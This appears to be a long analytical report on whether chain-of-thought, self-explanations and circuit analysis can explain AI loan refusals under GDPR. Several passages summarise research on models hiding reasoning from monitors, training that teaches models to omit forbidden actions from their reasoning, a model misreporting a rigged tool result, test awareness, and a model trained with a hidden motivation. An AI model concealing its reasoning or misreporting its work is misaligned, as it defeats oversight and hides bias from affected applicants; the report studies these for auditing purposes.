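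Reasoning can strongly affect the answer and still omit the original cause. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one of two loan applications that differed only in religion. Its sentence about the debt ratio may well have led to the refusal, and if so, it would pass every test in which researchers cut or corrupt it. But the applicant's religion may have led the model to write that sentence, and nothing in the text would reveal this. To find out, the lender has to change the religion in the application and have the model write its reasoning again, as an ordinary rerun does.

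A lender that rents its model usually can't insert its own text into the model's reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* proposes a test that needs only ordinary access, so it can be used on rented models. The test checks whether single reasoning steps are necessary or sufficient for the answer. However, a step that a researcher puts into the prompt may not affect the model the same way as one the model generated itself.

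### Asking the question both ways

Both kinds of test use artificial inputs, so critics could reasonably doubt that the results apply to ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, avoids this problem by using pairs of plain questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself. If it does so consistently over many runs, it is probably biased towards "yes" on that kind of question, and its reasoning each time is a coherent argument for an answer that the bias produced.

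The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small models. It was much lower for the strongest models of the time, at 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

A lender could use the same method by asking the model once whether to approve an application and once whether to refuse it. This takes only two queries and no special access to the model. But a low rate of contradictions is weak evidence of faithfulness. A model that penalised an applicant's religion would refuse the loan under both wordings and could leave religion out of its reasoning each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on paired questions, yet it left most of the hints in Chen and colleagues' tests out of its reasoning.

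### When the model needs the text

The main defence of chain-of-thought is that failures like these mostly occur on questions the model could answer without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes one. It repeats earlier experiments but makes the unwanted behaviour hard enough to require several steps of reasoning. The models then had to write out those steps, where a monitor could read them. They could learn to hide such reasoning, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

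OpenAI's results for Astra fit this account. OpenAI found no evidence that the model could hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that don't require written reasoning.

The defence helps much less with loans. Emmons and colleagues accept that rationalisation is a real problem when the aim is to audit a model for bias, and bias is most of what an applicant would want to find out about. A model can react to a foreign-sounding name without several paragraphs of reasoning. The defence is stronger for complicated files. If an applicant is self-employed and the model has to work out an affordable repayment from three years of accounts, the calculation in its reasoning probably contributed to the result. That may change, because AISI's mathematics tests suggest that the range of problems models can solve without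 writing out their working has grown quickly.

### How training changes the reasoning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines several stages of a model's development. It measures monitorability indirectly, by how much a model can do without reasoning text and how well it can control that text. Models that predicted ordinary text more accurately after their initial training could do more without reasoning text, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well, could increase control over the text, as could training on text generated by other models. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.

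The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without affecting accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that such training at first made a model mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents greater monitorability as a side effect of such training. The effect probably depends on the model and the tasks, so a lender can't infer much from a provider's use of reinforcement learning.

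Researchers are more worried about training that rewards or penalises the reasoning itself. A developer that penalises a model for writing about a forbidden action in its reasoning may teach it to keep taking the action without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) says the company continued to avoid training on the reasoning. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant pressure of this kind affected Astra.

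Providers can also grade a model's reasoning during training by mistake. OpenAI discovered that it had done this with some models, and after an investigation it judged substantial effects unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. An outsider could form that opinion only because OpenAI had disclosed the mistake and shared its evidence.

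A badly designed legal duty could create the same pressure. Suppose the law treated the chain-of-thought as the official explanation, and a model wrote that it was refusing a loan applicant partly because of her religion. The provider would have a strong incentive to train that sentence away, which is easier than removing the bias. Applicants would then get acceptable explanations for the same decisions, and authorities would lose some of their best evidence. No one has observed this in lending, but it follows fairly directly from what happens when developers penalise what a model writes in its chain-of-thought.

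### What lenders and applicants can read

Most of this assumes that someone has the full reasoning text, and the lender often does not. In their 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described interfaces that returned a summary of their newest models' reasoning while the provider kept the original. Anthropic said that a different model wrote the summary and that some business customers could arrange to see the full text. Lenders that run an open model themselves can save everything it writes.

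Access to the full chain of thought still seems restricted. In November 2026, Davies and Bearman recommended that providers give the unsummarised text to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders, which suggests that even these groups cannot count on getting it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to evaluate Astra before release and could read its reasoning for two of them. It had to compare the results with those of GPT-5.5 because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

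The providers have real reasons to withhold their models' full reasoning. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Still, several developers shared full reasoning from their internal models with the evaluation group METR under agreed terms, and Google DeepMind has said that it may give evaluators access in some circumstances.

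A summary is a weaker explanation than the reasoning it replaces, because it can add failures of its own. The reasoning might mention an applicant's mother tongue in one sentence out of two hundred, and a model that condenses it to five sentences could easily drop that one without the lender being able to tell. An outside auditor could run many of the tests, since *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides most of the data and the code for the score. But the tests on reasoning are of little use to an auditor who gets only a summary.

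The lender can try to avoid the problem by instructing the model to give its reasons in the visible answer before its decision. If the model has no hidden reasoning, this visible text is the chain-of-thought, and the lender can keep all of it. If the model does hidden reasoning first, it may reach the decision there, and the visible text is then closer to an explanation given afterwards. Lenders using Astra could not rule this out by turning hidden reasoning off, because in September OpenAI had no plans to offer that setting.

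### The refused loan

For the applicant with an income of 2,100 euros and one missed payment, the model might write that the lender should refuse because the income is low for the amount requested and the missed payment adds to the risk. This explanation is accurate in both version A and version B, so it doesn't show whether a clean payment record would be enough for approval. A more definite explanation, such as that the income alone rules out the loan, would imply version A. The lender could test that claim by removing the missed payment and rerunning the model. If the model then approved the loan, the claim was wrong.

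As an explanation, a chain of thought does best on intelligibility and contrast. Applicants can usually read it, although Davies and Bearman report that some frontier models have begun to use words in ways that people find unnatural, and OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" next to excerpts of some agents' reasoning. The lender can also instruct the model to compare refusal with approval, which is the right comparison for the applicant.

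A chain of thought does not meet the conditions that concern truth. A factor in the text may have had no effect on the decision, so each factor must be tested separately to establish causal truth. Coverage also needs a separate test, because a model can list factors correctly without working out which combination would have led to approval. The chain of thought is most likely to fail the condition of no material omission, and omissions seem to be common for the influences that matter most to an authority, such as religion. An authority can run these tests if the provider supplies the full reasoning and a working copy of the model, but it mostly can't if the provider supplies only a summary.

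A lender should therefore not send the chain-of-thought to the applicant as the explanation of a refusal. It should still keep whatever part of the text the provider supplies, because reading it is an easy way to find factors to test by rerunning the model. An authority can also use the text as evidence. If it gives the applicant's religion as a reason for refusal, that alone justifies an investigation, but a text that doesn't mention religion is very weak evidence that religion played no part in the decision.

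## Asking a model to explain its decision afterwards

A lender that cannot read the chain-of-thought can still ask the model to explain the refusal afterwards. The model then generates new text from an input that contains the file, the refusal and the question. Unlike a chain-of-thought, this explanation comes too late to influence the decision. It might still be accurate, because the model can draw on the activations it computed at each position in the file, and these may carry information about what led to the refusal. But nothing makes the model use that information rather than write what loan officers typically write about such files.

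Models can also justify decisions they did not make. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models short cases from hiring, medicine, credit and law, each with a decision attached, and asked them to justify it. Veldanda then asked the same models to justify the opposite decision in each case, and they did so in all but four instances, which were technical failures. A well-argued rejection letter is therefore no evidence that the model rejected the applicant for the reasons in the letter.

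### Predicting the model's other decisions

An explanation that describes how a model decides should help a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested this property, called counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. With the models of the time, such predictions were often wrong, and they were no more accurate when the explanations were more plausible.

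Suppose the model that refused the loan says it did so "because of the missed payment". A reader would expect it to approve an applicant with the same income and a clean record, and to refuse one with a higher income and the missed payment. The first prediction is wrong in version A, where either the low income or the missed payment is enough for refusal. The second is wrong in version B, where the model refuses only when both are present. An explanation that described how the two facts combine would let the reader predict both cases correctly.

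Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this kind of test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and the two cases in most pairs differed in one or two facts. Five other models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, first without its explanation of the first case and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

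gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.30, or 20%. The gains for all 18 models were between 11% and 37%. Random variation in a model's answers limits how high the gain can go, but it accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%. For two open models with gains of about 35%, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every case would have achieved gains of 78% and 91%.

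Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. For frontier models, the rate was around 7%. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on and kill four men or making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on and explained that, when the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve into the men. But on the more ordinary task of predicting people's incomes, changing someone's race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common.

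In some of these tests, the model gave its explanation before its answer, so the explanation could have influenced the answer. The cases were also short descriptions built from tables, which are simpler than a loan file with letters in it. Explanations seem to help less consistently when the output is free text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped readers predict a model's news summaries but worked much less well for medical suggestions.

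### Changing the facts that the explanation cites

A lender can also change the fact the model cited and rerun the model. The tests by Pawar and colleagues suggest that stated reasons often identify something real. But in a case like version A, the lender would see the missed payment's effect only after raising the income too.

A model's explanation is easiest to test when it can be fed back to the model as an input. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) asked models for such explanations, for example an edited text that should get a different answer, and then checked whether the models behaved as the explanations implied. The results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. The paper concludes that self-explanations cannot generally be trusted, and that being unable to check free-form explanations this way is no reason to trust them more.

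For a refused applicant, the most useful self-explanation would be the smallest change that leads to approval. In their 2025 study of decision boundaries, Mayne and colleagues had seven models predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, given only age and education, and change the case to flip the prediction. The changes worked 97% of the time on average, but when the researchers asked for the smallest change, that rate fell to 36%. On house prices, OpenAI's o3 always found a change that worked. But when it had to make a house expensive enough, it chose the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, in 46% of cases.

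In the loan example, the first kind of answer might be that the model would have approved an applicant with an income of 10,000 euros a month and a spotless record, which is true but gives the applicant almost no information. The second kind might be that 2,150 euros would have been enough, but the applicant could reach that income and be refused again. Unstable predictions do not explain the failures. For one model, 91% of the changes that failed also failed under all 50 rewordings of the task.

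*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that self-explanations can also change from one run to the next. A lender that asked a model twice might get two different reasons for the same refusal, so one explanation passing a test is little evidence that the next one would.

### The dispute over privileged access

People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to infer it from signs such as a facial expression. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that nobody else has. If a model had privileged access to the causes of its decisions, the lender would have a good reason to ask that model, rather than another, for an explanation.

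Some experiments suggest that models have a little information about themselves that other models lack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did better than a second model that they had trained on records of the first one's behaviour. In a 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with those of models from a different family that had given the same answer. The average gain from the explanations fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family, even though some of the replacements came from stronger models.

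That advantage is real but small. The substitutes still delivered about nine-tenths of the original gain, so most of the useful information was available to an outsider who knew only the case and the answer. Other studies found no advantage. Song and colleagues found that a model's judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched the probabilities it assigned to those sentences no better than other models' judgments did. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models also predicted their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models.

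*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested privileged access by changing activations directly. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern that a concept, such as text in capitals, produces in a Claude model, added it during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before the pattern had affected any text from which the model could have inferred the concept. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm" and that models may invent further details even when they detect the concept correctly.

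Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking for reasons afterwards. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer where it did not belong, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the activation pattern for "bread" before that point, the model called the word intentional. Its account therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text. But the second account was wrong, because the model had not chosen the word either time.

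Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model might notice only that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often classified these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when the researchers offered prompt manipulation as a third answer, the models could not reliably distinguish it from an injected thought. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations, so the objection may not apply to the models that did best.

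### Training models to explain themselves

Developers could also train a model to explain itself more accurately. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the original's answer would change without the hint, and to what. The copy's predictions were exactly right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for a different small model given the same training and 9% for Qwen3-8B without that training.

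Broader training data gave a less favourable result. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from mostly real conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts and rerunning the models. In 26 of 30 runs, for example, Gemma 3 27B misstated what a short piece of code would do, but it did so in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading parameters. Training models on such experiments made them better at predicting how an edit would change their behaviour, including on new kinds of prompts. But when two small models each learned to predict both themselves and the other, neither was better at predicting itself.

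Li and colleagues used a single kind of hint, which may explain why they found privileged access and Karvonen and colleagues did not. Training models to write explanations in their own words worked less well than training them to answer yes-or-no questions about specific edits. The trained explanations helped weak predictors, but their specific claims were often wrong and misled strong predictors. Li and colleagues say that people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods in high-stakes uses.

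Privileged access probably matters less for a legal explanation than this dispute suggests. A model could detect a concept in its activations without knowing what the concept caused. For example, it could correctly report that its activations represented the missed payment and still not know whether it would have approved the loan without that missed payment. An explanation can also be true without privileged access, since an outsider could guess the right factor. Privileged access would matter most to a lender that wanted to rely on the model's account without testing it, but the evidence for such access is too weak and too dependent on the task to justify that reliance.

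### Is the Dutch authority right?

The Dutch data-protection authority's draft guidance does not accept a model's explanation of its own decision as a valid explanation under the GDPR. The evidence supports rejecting explanations that nobody has tested. Even frontier models sometimes give explanations that mislead every predictor, and they are poor at finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision. A lender also can't tell which explanations are bad by reading them.

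However, the draft's reasoning, as PPC Land reports it, is too strong. A model may be unable to evaluate its own parameters, but the applicant does not need a report on them. A loan officer can correctly say that a missed payment decided the matter without understanding their own neurons. Models also have a small but consistent advantage over other models in explaining their own answers, which would be hard to account for if they could not explain themselves at all.

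A statement's validity also shouldn't depend on whether an analyst or the model first suggested it. If the lender has confirmed by rerunning the model that "We would have approved this loan without the missed payment," the statement is true either way. A better rule would prohibit lenders from sending a self-explanation without testing its claims. The authority's position is still a reasonable default for lenders that can't test them.

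### Unequal explanations

Even if every claim in a letter is true, some groups of applicants might get less informative letters than others. Veldanda tested this in May 2026 with 80 case templates and five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each template had two versions that differed only in a demographic signal, like the person's name. The decision was the same in both, and the models only had to justify it. Veldanda compared the justifications on eight measures, such as length, tone, hedging and reading difficulty.

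All eight measures showed highly significant differences, but this headline result is weak. Veldanda tested whether the absolute difference between two texts was greater than zero, and almost any change to a prompt will alter the output's length or wording. To show that the demographic signal was responsible, the study would have needed to compare these differences with those between outputs for two names from the same group.

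On average, justifications for Muslim applicants contained 1.55 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christian applicants, and justifications for women were 17 words longer than those for men. Length did not differ significantly by race. The result for religion rests on only eight templates. Four of the 25 comparisons were significant, when about one would be expected to look significant by chance if there were no real differences. These results are enough to justify a larger study, but not to conclude that models generally give Muslims worse explanations.

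The two justifications in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for the other. Veldanda also instructed the two models with the largest differences to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or hedging. A lender could avoid much of the problem by putting its test results into a standard letter instead of letting the model write each letter freely.

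### With and without reruns

| Condition | Self-explanation taken on trust | After the lender tests the cited factors |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | met if the lender asks why the model refused and did not approve | the same |
| Causal truth | unreliable | met for the factors that pass |
| Coverage | unreliable, especially for small changes | met if changing the cited factors together makes approval more likely than refusal |
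| No material omission | not met | still not met, because the tests cover only what the model cited |
| Intelligibility | usually good, but may differ between groups | the same, unless the lender uses a standard letter |
| Checkability | poor if the text is vague | good if an authority can run the same model version |

A tested self-explanation is clearly better than one taken on trust, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the reruns. The model's own account mainly suggests what to test, and another model could do that too. Karvonen and colleagues had an outside model propose causes and run 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, for about one to two dollars per case. They studied open models, so the same work on a frontier model might cost more.

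Testing only the cited factors could give false reassurance, because they could all pass even if a factor the model left out, such as religion, also counted against the applicant. So the lender has to test the forbidden factors whether or not the model mentions them.

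## Circuit analysis and other readings of a model's internals

Reruns can test only the factors someone has thought to list, but the model's activations might reveal others. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a way to turn the activations of frontier models into readable text, although the text is often partly wrong. Circuit analysis is an older, more detailed attempt to trace how particular internal components turned the input into the output. Both approaches need access that usually only the provider has.

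### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, worked with three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6. For each one, they trained two further copies of the model. The first copy receives the list of numbers at one position in a text, taken from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and writes a short description. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which the researchers score as

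score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h is the original list, ĥ is the reconstruction, and h̄ is the average list over many texts. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The three versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To make readable text more likely, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries. They also checked whether the copies had developed a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. Either change lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

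The descriptions still contain many false claims, and more training did not reduce them. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were right more often than those that appeared once. Readers can catch a false claim about the text by rereading it, but a false claim about what influenced the model's answer is harder to catch because there is nothing to compare it with.

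One experiment suggests that the descriptions can capture something the model uses. The instruction to Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at one position. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. In another experiment, the same technique changed the planned rhyme in a poem only about half the time.

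### What developers found before release

Anthropic used these descriptions in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model began its answer, and in the Russian case before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. The result is strong because the training data provided independent evidence for it.

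In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before it used the tool, and a second method, which traces how internal components influence an output, supported this. References to deception appeared only at the position of the misreported answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Under California's incident rules, a developer may have to make a similar judgment about a false account from its model.

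A third use is to check whether the model treats edited loan files as a test, which would make reruns misleading. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in 16% of cases in an evaluation of destructive coding, the descriptions showed signs that Opus 4.6 was representing its situation as a test, although the model never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and less than 1% in real conversations. Nobody can directly observe whether a model "believes" it is in a test, but the measured rate fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as it should if the measure works.

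The tools often fail to find hidden causes. Anthropic also gave automated auditors a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation. Auditors with the descriptions identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors that had only other tools. An authority could ask a provider to use the tools on a particular output and check the result by a second method, but it should expect many attempts to fail.

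Doing this for every applicant would also take a lot of compute. The first copy writes hundreds of tokens for each position it describes. At 300 tokens per position, describing every position in a 2,000-token loan file would take 600,000 tokens for just one layer.

### From neurons to features

A description might show that the activations contain information about a missed payment, but not how the model used it. Researchers use circuit analysis to try to find out how, and they start by looking for suitable components. Neurons, the individual units that transform the numbers at each position, are poorly suited because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

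A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites a list of activations x as a combination of "features", of which only a few are active at any time. If a is the list of feature activations and x̂ is the reconstruction, then

a = f(W₁x), x̂ = W₂a

and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty for active features. W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and f sets weak values to zero. With luck, each feature then corresponds to something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 6".

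Sparse autoencoders describe what the activations contain at one point in the model, while a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. It receives the numbers that enter a layer's neurons and predicts the numbers that leave them, again using only a few features at a time. This lets researchers calculate how one feature affects another. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which transcoders matched or beat sparse autoencoders on three small models.

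*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active at each token.

### A graph for one prompt

The researchers next build a replacement model by swapping the original model's neurons for the transcoder's features. The replacement matches the original only roughly. For an 18-layer research model, the best version predicted the same next token on half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

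To study a single prompt, researchers fix the copy's attention weights at their values from the original run. They also add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. With these corrections, the copy gives exactly the original output for that prompt, although it may produce that output in a different way.

From this copy the researchers draw an attribution graph, which links the input tokens, the active features and the output token. The strength of a link from feature s to feature t is

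strength = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the links into a feature add up to its total input. The feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so software removes those that matter least to the output. It measures influence over paths of every length. If A is a table showing what share of each node's input comes from each other node, then A² covers two-step paths, A³ covers three-step paths, and the total is A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. This pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

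People do most of the remaining work. They read texts in which a feature is active, check which output tokens it makes more likely, and label it. They then group features that seem to play the same role and test the graph by changing the features in the original model. If one group activates another in the graph, suppressing the first should weaken the second and change the output as predicted.

### How a model added 36 and 59

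Ameisen and colleagues applied this procedure to the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with 95. The graph showed two main parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for a sum of about 92. The other determined the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for a sum ending in 5. The two results combined to give 95.

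When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The estimate of the size was unchanged, but the last digit was now that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments therefore support the separation into two paths, although this simple account does not predict every result.

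Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked the same model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They repeated the analysis on this version of the question and found the same features as before, with no sign of the method the model had described. They suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic through a separate process.

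The Dutch data-protection authority's square-root example shows only that a self-explanation *could* be uninformative about the model, while the addition case adds evidence that one actually was. This would have been hard to detect through reruns, because both methods give 95 here and, if carried out correctly, the right answer to any other sum.

The addition case is a good reason to distrust a model's account of its own procedure. It is a weaker reason to distrust the factors the model names, because a model that describes its steps wrongly might still name the right factors.

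### How much remains unexplained

Addition was a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. They write that even in these examples, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller research model.

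Understanding one graph also took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). If a lender refused 1,000 applicants a month and each graph took three hours, the work would occupy about 20 people full-time. It would probably take more, because a loan file is much longer than those prompts.

Computing adds to the cost. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2, a family of open models, would take about 210 hours on an H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter version and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. A trained transcoder works for any prompt, so the cost per decision could become small. But frontier models are much larger than these two, and a provider that updates its model would have to check whether the old transcoder still fits.

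Researchers are trying to reduce both burdens. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for training such transcoders at scale, and *ADAG* (2026) is designed to describe the graphs automatically. Automatic labels would still need checking, because even experts get labels wrong. In the addition study, the researchers at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They found the error because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody could test a feature on every possible loan file.

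The graphs omit some computations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph showed that it answered "B" because of a feature active on the text after "(B)". The graph did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. This gap is serious for loan decisions, because a model uses attention to combine facts from different parts of a file. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

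The graphs also normally omit inactive features, although an output can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. To discover this, the researchers had to compare prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". So even an analysis of the model's internals may need a contrasting case. To explain why a model refused a loan, researchers might have to find features that would have been active had it approved the loan.

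### Testing whether a circuit is real

In a common test called activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. For the refused loan, they could run the model on a file with a clean payment record and copy the activations at that record into the run on the original file. If the model then approved the loan, the activations they replaced carried information that mattered to the refusal. Overdetermination causes the same problem here as it does for edits to the file. In version A, either fact is enough for refusal, so the model would still refuse the loan if researchers patched only the payment record.

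Patching every component separately takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. When Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs against real interventions, the influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also made the same changes in the corrected copy and in the original model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is more trustworthy about a single step than about a long chain.

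These checks are also fairly lenient. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and checked whether the output moved in the expected direction. They say their results may be accurate "at a very coarse level".

The transcoder can introduce errors, because it learns to reproduce the model's numbers and may do so through a different computation. In one example about capital cities, graphs from single-layer transcoders showed a chain of features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced one another, while the cross-layer version collapsed the chain into one early step. If the model contains the chain, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works. Lange and colleagues claim in the title of a 2026 critique, cited in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), that cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits.

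Other studies score a circuit by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. A score of 1 usually means the circuit alone does as well as the full model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a study in which the circuits the researchers interpreted scored only 0.21. Larger circuits can score higher, but they leave more to interpret. The scores also depend on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues, who found that seemingly minor changes to this step had large effects on the result.

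A more basic problem is that several circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical functions, keeping them small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. Many different circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms could also match the same network's internals. Nobody can search a frontier model exhaustively, so a researcher who finds one convincing circuit in it cannot know how many others would be equally convincing.

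Competing circuits matter to an applicant only if they have different legal consequences, for example if one runs from the postcode through a feature for ethnicity and another through a feature for property values. A provider that found both could report only the second. An authority would then have to ask for interventions whose predicted results differ between the two circuits, such as suppressing the ethnicity feature.

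There are also doubts about sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that the autoencoders did worse than much simpler classifiers at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and it reduced its work on them. In the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* of the same year, autoencoder features were no better than unprocessed activations at locating variables with a known role. One reason may be that the features do not divide concepts as people do. For example, a feature for US cities can fail to activate for New York and Los Angeles because more specific features cover them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve prompts that it completed with "during", they found no feature that was active on all twelve.

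### Replies and improvements

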